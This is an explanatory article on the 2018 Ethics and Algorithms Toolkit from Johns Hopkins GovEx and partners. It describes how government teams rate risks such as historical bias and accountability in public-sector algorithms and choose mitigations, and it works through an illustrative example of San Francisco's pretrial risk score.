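# The Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit of 2018: how it has governments assess and reduce the risks of an algorithm

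## Who made the toolkit, why, and what it contains

The Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit is a free set of five documents that government teams can use to judge the risks of an algorithm and decide what to do about them. The Center for Government Excellence (GovEx) at Johns Hopkins University, which helps governments use data, released it as a beta version in mid-September 2018. GovEx had three partners: San Francisco's data office DataSF, the Civic Analytics Network at Harvard University, and Data Community DC, a Washington association of people who work with data. A team answers questions about its algorithm, records the answers on a worksheet, and then looks up measures suited to the risks it has found.

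An algorithm here means a set of rules that turns data into a score, a recommendation or a decision. A computer usually applies the rules, but not always. Moore points out in *Algorithmic Transparency and Vendor Accountability*, a draft review of audit tools for the US Agency for Global Media, that in courts and human services agencies the algorithm may be a sheet of paper listing the steps an official should take to evaluate a case. The definition therefore covers both a printed points table and a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past examples.

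The toolkit's makers borrowed their method from risk management. An organisation that manages risk lists what could go wrong, estimates how serious each danger is, and chooses measures in proportion. These measures, called mitigations, include monitoring an algorithm's performance after launch and setting up an independent review board. A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. The method may be too complicated even for its designers to understand, or a vendor may keep the code closed. Either is awkward for a public body, which may have to explain to a resident how it reached a decision.

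### The scores governments were already using

Governments had long used algorithms for what The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cities are using data to make decisions more than ever* (2018) calls "counting" tasks, such as processing payroll and tracking calls to city hotlines. Rayid Ghani, then head of the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, told the newspaper that in recent years governments had also begun using them to deliver services. New York City has about a million properties and few inspectors, so it used building traits and records of past fires to choose which properties to inspect for fire risk. Chicago used data to identify the children most at risk of lead poisoning.

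Other scores more directly affected how officials treated a person. Judges in many places consulted risk assessments when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and some used them in sentencing. Critics objected that these algorithms relied on racially biased arrest data, according to Route Fifty's *Making Algorithms Less Biased* (2018). Arrest records show where the police made arrests, not necessarily where people committed crimes. If officers watched one neighbourhood more closely than another, a score based on their records will rate its residents as more dangerous. This is historical bias, unfairness that data carry over from the past practices they record.

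School systems and child welfare agencies had similar tools. Government Technology's *Anti-Bias Toolkit Offers Government a Closer Look at Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a teacher with consistently good evaluations whose marks suddenly drop when the evaluation is automated. Some localities used algorithms to judge whether a child was at risk of abuse or neglect, where missing a child at risk or wrongly flagging one who wasn't could do serious harm.

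The best-known evidence came from ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, which in 2016 examined software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its reporters analysed cases from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk (a false positive) at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. As a hypothetical example, if it wrongly flagged 20 of every 100 such white defendants, it would have flagged nearly 40 of every 100 such black defendants. The finding covers only people who did not reoffend, so it does not show that the software rated black defendants in general as high risk twice as often. Smart Cities Dive noted that the software mislabelled white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants.

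A false positive at a bail hearing harms the defendant. According to an essay hosted by the Online Ethics Center, people denied bail are less likely to keep their jobs, homes and families, and more likely to plead guilty even when they are innocent. Some disputes like the one over ProPublica's figures may also come from a real conflict between values rather than carelessness, according to the essay. When they do, more diligent staff and cleaner data will not settle them, and someone has to choose between the values.

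In 2018 researchers at Dartmouth College also tested the accuracy of COMPAS, the program that ProPublica had examined, against that of people recruited online who had no training in criminal justice. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time and the untrained people 67 percent, with the same degree of bias in both sets of predictions. The researchers then matched the program's accuracy with their own algorithm, which used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. This was one test of one tool, but it weakened the usual argument that such scores are more accurate and impartial than people.

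### From a summer internship to a conference in New York

Andrew Nicklin, director of data practices at GovEx, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ProPublica's story spurred him to work with other researchers on a toolkit. Charlie Moffett, an intern in San Francisco's data office in the summer of 2017, did what DataSF describes as the foundation research for the toolkit. The toolkit's home page mentions a DataSF research paper, which probably came out of that work.

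The project began with a small workshop in San Francisco in February 2018. McKinney (2019), in *Our Algorithms are Biased*, recalls that participants discussed data science and transparency for laypeople, and left convinced that data scientists and everyone else needed something to bridge the gap between them. Miriam McKinney, one of the toolkit's five authors, was then a data analyst at GovEx and a recent graduate of Columbia University. Nicklin was the other author from GovEx. Joy Bonaguro had become San Francisco's first chief data officer in 2014 and had since moved to the company Corelight as director of people, operations and data. Dave Anderson sat on the advisory board of Data Community DC, and Jane Wiseman was a senior fellow at Harvard's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation. Most of the press named Harvard's Civic Analytics Network as the formal partner, but the toolkit's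 home page names Harvard DataSmart.

The team found it difficult to design a way of scoring risk that could handle advanced data science without overwhelming an ordinary government employee. By McKinney's account, the first version was a "lengthy, clunky, formal document", which the team cut down into a shorter, colour-coded one. They also collected comments from prospective users and revised the toolkit as they went, according to GovEx's *Data Points Podcast Episode 57*.

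The beta version debuted at the Data for Good Exchange, a conference held at Bloomberg's New York headquarters on Sunday, 16 September 2018 (Bloomberg, *D4GX 2018 Keynote*, 2018). Officials from several governments tried the toolkit on their own algorithms there. The conference also seems to have influenced the text, since the last assumption on the home page, that all people have bias, includes a note thanking the event.

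### What the makers wanted, and what they took for granted

One reason for the project, according to its home page (reproduced in beSpacific's *Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit*), was that the makers "saw a gap". They had found plenty of calls to action and policy papers, including DataSF's own, but nothing that a practitioner could use as a repeatable, manageable process. Nicklin said in a statement in Route Fifty's *Is that algorithm safe to use?* (2018) that government employees had no process or tool for working out how risky their algorithms were, or for managing the risks.

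The gap was perhaps a little narrower than that. New York City had set up a task force in spring 2018 to study its automated decisions, and Ghani's group in Chicago released software that year that cities could use to check their data for biases. But the task force's recommendations were more than a year away, and audit software suits people who can already work with data. Neither gave programme managers a list of questions they could soon use in a meeting.

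The second reason was that governments were already familiar with managing risk in other parts of their work, so the makers could present algorithms as one more class of risk instead of asking officials to learn a new ethical theory. Bonaguro described the result as something officials could use immediately, "without complicated policy or overhead". But risk management works best on dangers that people can rank as higher or lower, and it helps less when two groups disagree about what would count as a fair result.

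The makers set themselves three goals:

- to elicit conversation;
- to encourage teams to evaluate risk together;
- to prompt teams to plan mitigations before harm occurs.

All three concern what staff do. None sets a standard for the algorithm itself, such as equal error rates for different groups, so a team could achieve all three and still deploy an unfair algorithm.

These goals rest on five assumptions. The makers assumed that governments will inevitably use algorithms, and that the people who collect data usually do so separately from those who later analyse and use it, and with different intentions. They also assumed that all data, all algorithms and all people have bias.

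The first assumption applies to government as a whole, not to each project, so it is less of a concession to the industry than it looks. Nicklin told Route Fifty that if a project turns out to be too risky, officials "may want to consider not doing it". The second assumption explains why the toolkit focuses so much on where data come from. Records that an agency gathered for one purpose can mislead when reused for another, and the analyst who reuses them may know little about how they were gathered.

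Nicklin presented the three statements about bias as a chain: people are biased, therefore data are biased, therefore algorithms are biased. The logic is loose, because a biased person can still record a temperature correctly and "bias" refers to several different faults in the chain. It works better as a starting point for a meeting. If every algorithm has some bias, nobody has to defend a project against the charge of having any, and the team can discuss how much there is, whom it affects and what to do about it. McKinney similarly argued that officials should admit the problem without guilt or shame and then work on it, since algorithms that start out imperfect can be improved.

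Some of the press coverage promised much more. Government Technology opened its article by claiming that the toolkit could help local governments "guarantee" that their automated decisions are free of bias. Smart Cities Dive wrote that it would help cities ensure the same thing, and Polit, writing for the news site MeriTalk, described it as a way to "remove bias" from decisions. These accounts contradict the makers' own assumption that no algorithm is free of bias. Some of this optimism came from GovEx, whose press release, as quoted by Polit, gave the main goal as "to ensure automated decisions are fair" and to minimise unintentional harm to residents. That is a stronger aim than any of the three on the home page. In the same Government Technology article, Nicklin called the toolkit "a place to start a conversation", which fits its design much better.

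### The five documents

Moore's review includes descriptions of the documents that appear to be GovEx's own. The documents form a set, and a new user would read them roughly in this order.

1. *Overview and Introduction* gives the background. It has definitions, a few real-life scenarios in which a government might apply the toolkit, and an explanation of the main types of machine learning. In supervised learning, for instance, a program learns from examples that already carry the right answer, while in unsupervised learning it looks for patterns without such answers. McKinney adds that the opening material also acquaints readers with "black box" and with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

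2. *Part 1: Assess Algorithm Risk* contains six main questions, or steps, through which a team characterises its algorithm. Many of the steps have several components, with instructions for summarising them into one result.

3. *Worksheet for Part 1* exists because its makers found that users could easily lose their way in Part 1. The team notes its answers on it step by step and combines them into overall risk ratings.

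4. *Part 2: Manage Algorithm Risk* matches mitigations to the risks that the team found in Part 1, so two teams with different algorithms will come away with different lists.

5. *Appendices* are optional reading. The first is a list of detailed questions for a team that wants to understand its data better, and the second gives further background on bias and how easily it arises.

Nicklin told Route Fifty that the makers wanted something practical and "not oriented toward a data science expert", and the overview defines terms for readers who have never built a model. An official will still need help with some answers, which depend on facts that only a data analyst, the information technology staff or the vendor will have. In its description of the worksheet, GovEx advises users to involve such people.

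Governments can also adapt the documents. McKinney wrote that by February 2019, two US cities had told the authors they had "forked" the toolkit, meaning they had made their own copy to work from, and were using it to structure data science projects.

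## How a team rates an algorithm's risks

A team first assesses how risky its algorithm is, and in what ways. It answers the questions in Part 1 and combines the results on the worksheet into what Moore's review calls "overall risk values". Press reports and the review describe the factors that a team rates, but they do not set out the six steps or give the rule for combining the answers, so the factors are the best guide to how Part 1 works. Nicklin explains them most fully in an interview with Route Fifty.

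### Six steps and seven kinds of risk

Route Fifty reported that GovEx had collapsed the risk factors into seven categories, one more than the number of steps. It named only one, accountability risk. The two numbers can both be right, since the team works through a question at each step and rates the categories of risk at the end. A step with several components could therefore lead to more than one rating. A step about data, for instance, might produce one rating for whether the data suit the purpose and another for historical bias. This is a guess, but it fits the plural in "overall risk values", which suggests that a team finishes with several ratings rather than one.

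According to Route Fifty, the toolkit describes the characteristics of low-, medium- and high-risk historical data. A team compares its own data with the three descriptions and picks the nearest. The other factors may well work the same way. Such ratings rank risks but do not measure how much worse a high risk is than a medium one.

### Whom the algorithm affects, and how badly

Officials should find out how many residents an algorithm will affect before they use it, Route Fifty reported. The number matters because a bad rule in a city's software affects everyone the city puts through it, while a caseworker's bad habit harms only the people in that caseload. An error rate of 2 percent means 10 wrong results in a programme of 500 people and 10,000 in a programme of 500,000.

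A team has to consider how severe the harm could be as well as how many people the algorithm affects. Software that times traffic signals affects nearly everyone in a city, but a mistake usually delays each driver by a few minutes. A score used to help decide whether to take a child from its parents may affect only a few hundred families a year, but a mistake can do lasting damage to any of them.

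A later survey gives some evidence that the toolkit covers both. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, compared 16 frameworks for assessing the risks of AI, which they had collected in November 2022. They sorted what each framework examines into types:

- a hazard is a source of harm outside the system;
- exposure means the people or property that the harm could reach;
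- a vulnerability is a weakness inside the system, such as a flaw in its data.

They found that the toolkit deals with all three, as well as human wellbeing and human rights. Their entry for the toolkit needs some caution because it lists the toolkit as having no mitigations, although all of Part 2 is about them. They may have looked mainly at the questions in Part 1.

A total can also hide who bears the harm. An algorithm that affects 1 percent of a city's residents can look minor even when most of them live on the same few streets. The Ethics and Algorithms Toolkit warns that algorithms "can harbor biases against disadvantaged groups or reinforce structural discrimination", a passage quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Discrimination can also reinforce itself. If a score sends more police to a neighbourhood, the officers will probably make more arrests there, which will raise the neighbourhood's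 next score.

### Where the data come from

A team also has to establish how and when the algorithm's data were collected. Both affect whether the data describe the people the algorithm will assess. Data from ten years ago may describe residents who have since moved away, and data from an online form leave out residents who never used it.

The reason for collecting the data matters just as much, and a team cannot rate a dataset without also knowing what the algorithm will do with it. Suppose a city uses its log of telephone complaints about potholes to rank streets for repair. The log may be an accurate record of calls but a much less accurate record of potholes, because it favours streets whose residents have the time to call and expect the city to respond. The same data would have been low risk if the city had used them only to plan staffing for its call centre.

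Reusing data can be inappropriate even when the data are accurate and complete. A resident who gives a clinic details about an illness may not expect the city to use them to look for benefit fraud. Xia and colleagues list privacy and security among the principles the toolkit covers, and both are relevant to this part of the assessment.

Many programme managers will not know enough about the history of their data, such as who collected it and why, to answer with confidence. The detailed questions in the first appendix can help them before they choose a rating.

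### Historical bias

As an example of a high rating, Nicklin told Route Fifty that an algorithm could be at "high risk of historical bias" if it uses an old dataset that has been through several cultural and organisational changes.

Data collected over many years can be unfair if the agency's standards changed during that time. Age alone isn't the problem, since a long run of rainfall measurements is more useful than a short one. But a housing department might have thirty years of records on whether tenants were "suitable". In the early years, officials may have marked down single mothers. A later director dropped that practice, and a merger with another department then changed the form, but the judgements all went into the same column. A program that learns from the whole column will treat them as one consistent standard, and it may bring back a practice the department gave up long ago.

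Each organisational change also makes the data harder to check, because the people who knew what an entry meant have probably left. This may be why Nicklin mentioned these changes as well as the number of years.

New data can carry historical bias too. Last year's arrest records reflect where the police patrolled last year. A team that treated Nicklin's example as a test of age would wrongly give such records a low rating. The second appendix, on bias, may help readers who think of bias as prejudice. They will look for a prejudiced official, and the pothole log's bias did not come from one.

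### Accuracy and technical error

An algorithm can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to past unfairness. A programmer may make a mistake, two databases may record dates differently, or a model may have too few examples to learn from. There is little evidence on how Part 1 treats such errors. Xia and colleagues include reliability and safety, by which they mean avoiding unintended failures, among the principles that the toolkit addresses.

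An algorithm can score as highly accurate and still have a lot of historical bias, which is a strong reason to rate the two risks separately. A team normally measures accuracy by comparing an algorithm's predictions with records of what happened later. If the algorithm predicts new crimes but the records show only new arrests, it will score well by predicting where the police make arrests. Because the bias is in the test as well as in the data, the test cannot reveal it.

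A team also can't tell from a single accuracy figure who suffers from the errors. Two algorithms can both be right 65 percent of the time even if one spreads its false positives evenly and the other makes most of them among black defendants. ProPublica found this kind of racial disparity in false positives in Broward County. To rate technical error properly, a team needs separate false positive and false negative rates for each group of residents, since the two kinds of error harm people in different ways.

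### Accountability risk

Accountability risk is the danger that nobody can explain, review or answer for what an algorithm decides. It is the only one of the seven categories whose contents Nicklin described. According to Route Fifty's summary, the team has to establish who or what makes the decisions and how, whether anyone can explain them, and whether there is a review process.

**Who or what decides.** An algorithm can inform an official, recommend an action or take the decision itself. A city could use the same fire-risk score in all three ways. It could show inspectors the scores as colours on a map and let them choose which buildings to visit, give each inspector a ranked list of ten buildings for the day, or have the software book the visits and send out the notices. The score is equally accurate in each case, but each step towards automation removes a point at which a person might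 notice an error, such as a listed building that no longer exists.

Nicklin said that an algorithm that makes decisions automatically is much riskier than one that only presents information. He added that automatic decisions are typical of smart city projects, in which sensors and software run parts of a city's services. A harmless project, such as one that dims street lamps when a road is empty, can therefore get a high rating on this point.

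An algorithm that makes recommendations is harder to rate. A judge or caseworker is formally free to disagree with it, but an official who has forty cases to get through and expects blame for ignoring a warning may follow the score nearly every time. The algorithm then effectively makes the decision. A team could check for this by counting how often officials depart from the recommendations, though a low count may also mean that the recommendations are good.

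Moore notes that all automated decision systems involve some human participation, and that people remain responsible for how a system receives its data, how an agency uses it, and how staff interpret and act on the results. Even with full automation, "the computer decided" is never a complete answer to who made the decision, because people chose the software and set the score above which it acts.

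The team considers whether anyone can explain the algorithm's result. Officials will sometimes have to be able to say, as Nicklin put it, "Here's why an algorithm made a decision". According to Nicklin, algorithms without machine learning are much easier to explain than those that use complex data science. An official using a printed points table can tell a defendant that two missed court dates added four points and that the limit was three. If a model weighs several hundred facts against each other, the official may be able to give only the score.

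A clear explanation lowers accountability risk, but it does not make the result fairer. The points table may count arrests that came from uneven policing, which would make the score unfair even though everyone can see how it was calculated. Being able to trace the score still helps, because the defendant's lawyer knows what to challenge.

**Whether there is a review process.** Review lowers the risk because it gives the agency a chance to find and correct mistakes, but it matters who can start it. An agency that samples a hundred decisions each year may find a general fault, but this is of little use to a resident who lost a benefit and whose case was not in the sample. Xia and colleagues have a separate principle, contestability, for people's ability to challenge a decision and seek redress. They found it in only five of the 11 frameworks that state their principles, and the toolkit was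 not one of the five. If they read the toolkit correctly, a team could count an internal review as lowering the risk even if no resident can start one.

According to Nicklin, an agency may need to audit an algorithm to reproduce the conditions that led to a result or to adjust the algorithm. Both are difficult without access to the code, so he considered algorithms riskier when the agency lacks that access. To reproduce a past decision about a resident, an auditor may also need the version of the software that was running at the time and the data it held on that resident.

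The problem arises most often with vendors, who may treat their methods as trade secrets. Moore points out that procurement officers often lack the technical expertise to evaluate what they are buying, and that many vendors of these systems sell almost only to governments. As a result, the vendor knows far more than the buyer and can exaggerate what a product does. It can also offer a discount that an agency short of money will find hard to refuse. The team that later rates the algorithm may get much of its information from the company that sold it.

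An auditor can still check some things about an algorithm when its code is closed. Route Fifty mentions audits of an algorithm's output, which require only the scores and a record of what happened afterwards. These audits can show that an algorithm treats two groups differently, though usually not why. A team should give a closed system a better rating if it has complete records of its output than if it has none.

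### What a combined rating can hide

The more a team condenses its answers, the more information it loses. Suppose a city rates two projects. One is a printed points table used to recommend to a judge whether to release a defendant before trial. The other is a vendor's software that sets the timing of traffic signals without human approval. The ratings below are hypothetical.

| Risk | Points table for bail | Traffic-signal software |
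|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person from an error | High | Low |
| Number of people affected | Medium | High |
| Historical bias | High | Low |
| Role in the decision | Medium | High |
| Difficulty of auditing the code | Low | High |

If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, both projects total 11 and average 2.2, so both are rated medium. If the city uses the worst rating instead, both are rated high. Neither rule comes from the toolkit. The points table can keep an innocent person in jail, while the signal software will mostly annoy drivers, but the city could not tell from either rule's grades which project to worry about. Another fault of the average is that it assumes the step from low to medium is as large as the step from medium to high. A worksheet that keeps the ratings separate avoids much of this trouble, provided that the team does not report only the overall impression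 to its director.

Some answers also depend on others. If a vendor will not open its code or share its test results, the team has little basis for calling the software accurate, and a low rating for technical error only reflects the vendor's opinion. A team using a paper worksheet has to notice such connections itself. Xia and colleagues found that many frameworks list their questions without considering how they are connected. Among the 16 frameworks, they saw some progress only in the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI, an online tool that can change its later questions in response to earlier answers.

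Two careful teams can also rate the same algorithm differently. For example, a child welfare office might use a score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Data analysts might count as affected the 300 children whom the office investigated last year, while caseworkers might count everyone in the 4,000 households that the software scored, including families who never learned of it. The analysts might write that the algorithm recommends, because a supervisor signs every decision. The caseworkers might write that it decides, because they have not seen a supervisor overrule it for months. The teams could also disagree about the data if only one of them regards a change of director as an organisational change.

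Xia and colleagues make this criticism of the whole field, because the frameworks they surveyed rely mainly on the subjective judgement of the people who fill them in, whose beliefs and experience can bias the results. They recommend that developers add more objective tools and techniques. Some frameworks, such as the Canadian government's impact assessment, calculate a score automatically from the answers, whereas people using the toolkit have to work out the ratings themselves. Automatic calculation prevents arithmetic mistakes and ensures that the same answers always produce the same score, but it would not settle the dispute in the child welfare office, where the two teams gave different answers.

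The office could settle part of it by counting how often supervisors overrule the score and testing the error rates for different groups of families. But the teams can't measure whether a family that the software scored and then passed over counts as affected. For questions like that, a written reason beside each rating is probably more useful than a finer scale, because it lets a second team see where its own judgement differs.

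## How a team chooses measures against the risks

After recording its ratings on the worksheet, a team turns to Part 2 to find ways to reduce the risks. The news site StateScoop counted 20 mitigations there. A team uses its separate ratings to pick the ones it needs, because it couldn't tell from an overall grade of "high" which problems to address. The city that ranks streets for repair from a log of complaint calls would look for ways to deal with one-sided data. A city with a vendor's traffic-signal software would look for ways to check a system whose code it can't read.

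### What the measures do

Accounts of the toolkit list only a few of the 20 measures: dropping datasets that repeatedly show historical bias, running a programme to monitor performance, and setting up an independent review board or public advisory group.

In Brink News' *Algorithms Are Fraught with Bias. Is There a Fix?*, a member of the toolkit's team explains that the makers separated historical bias from technical bias, which concerns how accurate and representative the data are, because they wanted readers to consider the history of their data. The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. If an online form leaves out older residents, a city can collect the missing answers by telephone. But another year of arrest records would only repeat the bias of the earlier ones, so the city may have to use the most drastic remedy and drop the dataset.

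After a team removes the column for race, a program can still pick up much of the same information from postcodes. Removing data may also make the program useless. The essay in Brink News warns that limiting the data "does not eliminate disparity; it cripples the predictive tool", which is hard to reconcile with removing data as a mitigation. On predicting crime, its author concludes that a government must either use data that fairly represent incidents or accept that it has no basis for a prediction. If the biased dataset is the only one available, a team that removes it has to abandon the project.

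A monitoring programme deals mainly with technical error. The agency keeps checking the algorithm's accuracy after launch, because an algorithm that did well in testing can fail once conditions change. For example, a fire-risk score built on old records may become inaccurate after landlords rewire the city's oldest housing. Monitoring doesn't correct errors by itself, so someone also needs the authority to change the algorithm or switch it off.

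The review board or advisory group is meant for services that reach large populations. City staff and residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, formed a similar body, the Open Data Review Board, in about 2015 to recommend policies for the city's datasets, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Josh Wolff, who ran the city's open-data programme, said that cities would need such committees as they used more algorithms, to understand "how the pieces are working together". Such a board might notice that three departments rely on the same faulty dataset, which separate project teams could easily miss.

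Such a board also lowers accountability risk, because officials have to explain the algorithm to people who did not build or buy it. Residents still need a separate way to appeal, since the board does not rehear individual cases.

A board can't inspect a vendor's code either, unless the contract allows it. Moore lists some practices for this problem that come from the consulting firm Deloitte rather than the toolkit. An agency can write its expectations into vendor contracts, keep an inventory of the AI its vendors use, and regularly test a sample of it, starting with the riskiest systems.

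### When a team should not start

GovEx accepts that in "a few cases" the risks will be too severe for a project to go ahead. Nicklin told Route Fifty that stopping a project is one possible corrective action, like monitoring or a review board. He gave no score at which a team must stop, so officials have to judge whether the risk left after all practical measures is still too high.

Deciding to stop is part of risk management because the method involves comparing dangers with benefits, and sometimes the dangers are greater. *Manage*, later guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes this decision an explicit step, in which organisations determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed. It describes formally weighing the negative risks against the benefits as a standard practice.

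A project can also fail this test because its benefits are small. Philadelphia's police tried a program that suggested where to send patrol vehicles and saw no results. Kevin Thomas, the department's director of research and analysis, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such tools had added nothing to what the department's own analysts could do. The newspaper does not connect this case with the toolkit, but the case shows why a team should ask how useful an algorithm is before spending money to make it safer.

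Not starting has a downside too, since the agency will still make the decision in some other way. Brink News quotes the law professor Sandra Mayson, who argues that rejecting algorithms in favour of judges' own risk assessments means discarding "the precise mirror for the cloudy one". Her argument depends on the algorithm being more precise than the judges. In the Dartmouth test, untrained people did about as well as COMPAS, which is a reason to make a vendor prove that its algorithm is more precise. The test did not include judges, so it does not show that judges would do better without a score.

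### What the measures cost

GovEx warns that some of its recommendations bring "significant burdens" and suit large programmes better, such as those that support the social safety net. A review board costs about the same however many people the algorithm affects. If a board costs $200,000 a year, that is 50 cents a person in a benefits programme with 400,000 recipients, but $400 a family in a child welfare programme with 500 families. The child welfare agency may well refuse to pay that much, even though a mistake could separate a child from its parents. One solution is a board that serves the whole city, as Cambridge's does.

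GovEx adds that teams often need executive and political support. Some measures create conflicts that a project manager can't settle. To drop a dataset, an analyst may have to tell another department that its records are unfair. A public advisory group may criticise the officials who set it up, and a mayor may have to account for the money spent on a cancelled project.

Moore notes that adding controls to a finished system typically costs far more than including them in the design. A team that first opens Part 2 after its agency has signed a contract may therefore no longer be able to afford the measures it needs.

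### A worked example: San Francisco's pretrial score

San Francisco, whose data office helped make the toolkit, also used a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) examined the PSA in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*. They used Ethical OS rather than the GovEx toolkit, along with a model of what changes when people hand a task to a machine. The ratings below are therefore an illustration based on their facts, many of which date from 2018.

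Court staff enter nine facts about a defendant, including age at arrest, earlier convictions and missed court dates. The PSA adds up points for these facts to produce three scores, which rate the risk that the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The judge sees the first two on a six-point scale and the third as a flag, along with a recommendation. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, derived the points from 1.5 million cases in about 300 US jurisdictions. It published the nine factors and their points but not the data or the statistical model behind them.

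| Risk | Illustrative rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person from an error | High | An innocent defendant may stay in jail |
| Number of people affected | Medium | The score covers defendants, not all residents |
| Historical bias | High | Criminal records partly reflect past policing |
| Technical error | High | Most released defendants with top scores still came to court |
| Role in the decision | High | Judges usually follow advice to detain |
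| Explanation and review | Medium | The points are public, but the data behind them are not |

The rating for technical error relies on court data from Kentucky. Among released defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for missing court, 26 percent missed it, and among those who scored 6, 32 percent did. The figures for new violent crime were 3 and 4 percent. The score for missing court was still somewhat informative, since only 14.8 percent of all released defendants missed court. But a judge who detained everyone with a 5 would have jailed about three people who would have appeared for each one who would have missed court.

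Faddoul and colleagues go further and mistakenly compare the PSA's 64 percent with the 85 percent accuracy they say releasing everyone would achieve. The 64 percent is the chance that a defendant who missed court had a higher score than one who appeared. Releasing everyone treats all defendants alike, so it would get 50 percent on that measure.

The rating for the PSA's role in the decision rests on weaker evidence. A representative of the San Francisco Public Defender's Office told the researchers that judges followed over 90 percent of recommendations not to release, which is a single estimate from the defence side. In a survey for the foundation, however, 80 percent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their decisions.

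The high rating for historical bias would lead the team to consider dropping some of the data. The foundation had already left out postcode, income and juvenile convictions, all of which correlate strongly with race. Of the nine facts that remain, all but age come from police or court records. The team could reduce the effect of uneven policing by removing the most doubtful of these, perhaps convictions for minor offences, but it could not remove them all and still have a useful score. The Dartmouth researchers matched the accuracy of COMPAS using only age and prior convictions, which suggests that a shorter list might be just as accurate, but prior convictions are among the facts most likely to reflect historical bias.

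To monitor performance, the city could compare a sample of the nine entries with the court files. Staff typed the entries in by hand, and an entry error reportedly contributed to a low score for a man who committed a murder in San Francisco while free on bail. The city could also test how the PSA treats age. A defendant arrested just before turning 23 gets two more points for new crime than one arrested just after, though a person's behaviour is unlikely to change that much in a few days.

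Wrongful detention would be much harder to detect, because nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have come to court. If judges detain 90 of every 100 people whom the PSA recommends detaining, the city can learn only from the other ten, and the judges probably released those ten because they looked safer than the rest. Monitoring would lower the risk from clerical mistakes and odd scoring rules but leave much of the risk of jailing people needlessly.

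**Setting up a review board.** The severity of the harm would justify a board, even if the number of defendants alone might not. Some of the board's work would concern rules that the county controls. Counties could choose charges that automatically led to a recommendation against release, whatever the defendant's score. Faddoul and colleagues would abolish these overrides, or at least stop counties from adding more. The board could also ask the foundation to publish its statistical model and an anonymised part of its data, as the researchers recommend. If the foundation refused, the city would have to accept the secrecy or find another tool.

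No board could remove the conflict between two ideas of fairness. One is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. The other is that innocent people in every group should have the same chance of a false positive. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and in each group 40 percent of those with a high score and 10 percent of those with a low score miss court, so the score is calibrated. If 50 people in the first group have high scores, 75 of the group will come to court, 30 of them with high scores, so the false positive rate is 40 percent. If 20 people in the second group have high scores, 84 will come to court, 12 of them with high scores, so the rate is about 14 percent.

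The Kentucky data suggest that the PSA was roughly calibrated between black and white defendants, so it probably had this problem. The city can't have both kinds of fairness unless the groups miss court equally often or the predictions are perfect. A board could choose between them in public, which would make the choice easier to challenge, but one group would still lose by it.

**A city could change what a high score leads to.** An interviewee told the researchers that the PSA did not distinguish a defendant who might flee to Mexico from a homeless one who had no phone or calendar. A reminder or a bus ticket may be enough to get the second person to court. If the city used high scores to decide who gets this help, a false positive would waste a bus fare rather than keep a defendant in jail for weeks. This idea comes from the study, not from the known parts of the toolkit. It would reduce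 the harm from errors, but it would not make the score more accurate or deal with defendants who meant to flee.

With four high ratings, the team would also have to consider giving up the PSA score. The case for keeping it is that the Public Defender's Office, which had reason to be critical, said more people were getting out before trial because of it. Without the PSA, judges would go back to relying on their own judgement and on bail amounts that poorer defendants often can't pay.

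Faddoul and colleagues propose a compromise, the Handoff Tree. Their program would sort defendants into groups with similar records and make a prediction only for groups whose past cases clearly tended toward one outcome. It would show the error rate beside each prediction and leave uncertain cases to the judge. This would reduce the score's influence on decisions where it is least reliable, though the judge's biases would remain. The researchers illustrated the design with an example that used only age and missed court dates, so a city would need to test it on real cases before relying on it.

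## What it takes to use the toolkit, and what is known of the results

GovEx doesn't expect one person to complete the toolkit alone. According to a description of the worksheet that Moore appears to have copied from GovEx, users "will almost certainly need additional people to help", such as stakeholders, data analysts, information technology staff or a vendor's representative. They should also expect Part 1 to take more than a few hours, because some steps lead to long discussions.

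### Who has to be in the room

Suppose a city is considering using a vendor's score to choose which rented homes to inspect. It would need several people to fill in the worksheet properly, because each knows something the others don't. The programme manager knows what inspectors will do with the score. An analyst can check whether the complaint records leave out tenants who were afraid to complain, and the IT staff know whether the city will keep old versions of the software. Only the vendor knows exactly how the score works, and only tenants can say what tends to happen to them after an inspector's visit.

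The toolkit's makers seem to have overestimated how much users know about their data, or at least how often one person knows it all. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, which lists the toolkit, they assume that users understand their own data and the basics of algorithms. But they also assume that the people who collect data usually work separately from those who use them. If so, a single department will often not fully understand its data, so it has a practical reason to invite someone from the office that collected them.

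Discussion is also a goal in itself. McKinney watched a city's staff talk about the toolkit and was pleased that it led them into different conversations, since this was what the makers intended. The makers had their own arguments while writing it. The essay in Brink News lists four:

- whether to define older data as historically biased;
- whether a benefit to everyone outweighs harm to an individual;
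- whether it is unethical to use an algorithm that people can't interpret;
- whether unintended outcomes should count as much as intended ones.

The city with the inspection score could easily face the second of these. Inspectors using the score might find more dangerous flats than they do now, but a few tenants might lose their homes when the city closes a building. A team can spend an afternoon discussing whether the benefit justifies the harm and still disagree, so someone needs the authority to decide.

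### The reported uses

Nearly all the reports of governments using the toolkit date from its first six months, and most come from its makers.

The best-documented use of the toolkit is a workshop at the Data for Good Exchange in September 2018. Route Fifty reported that New York City tested the toolkit on the automation behind its teacher evaluations, while other local governments tried it on algorithms for judging whether a child is at risk of abuse or neglect. The tests probably took place in a workshop on how governments can detect bias in their data projects, one of four held that day. Each workshop had room for only about 50 people, and queues formed outside, according to *Making Analytics Count at Data for Good Exchange* (2018), an article from PCMA, an association of conference organisers.

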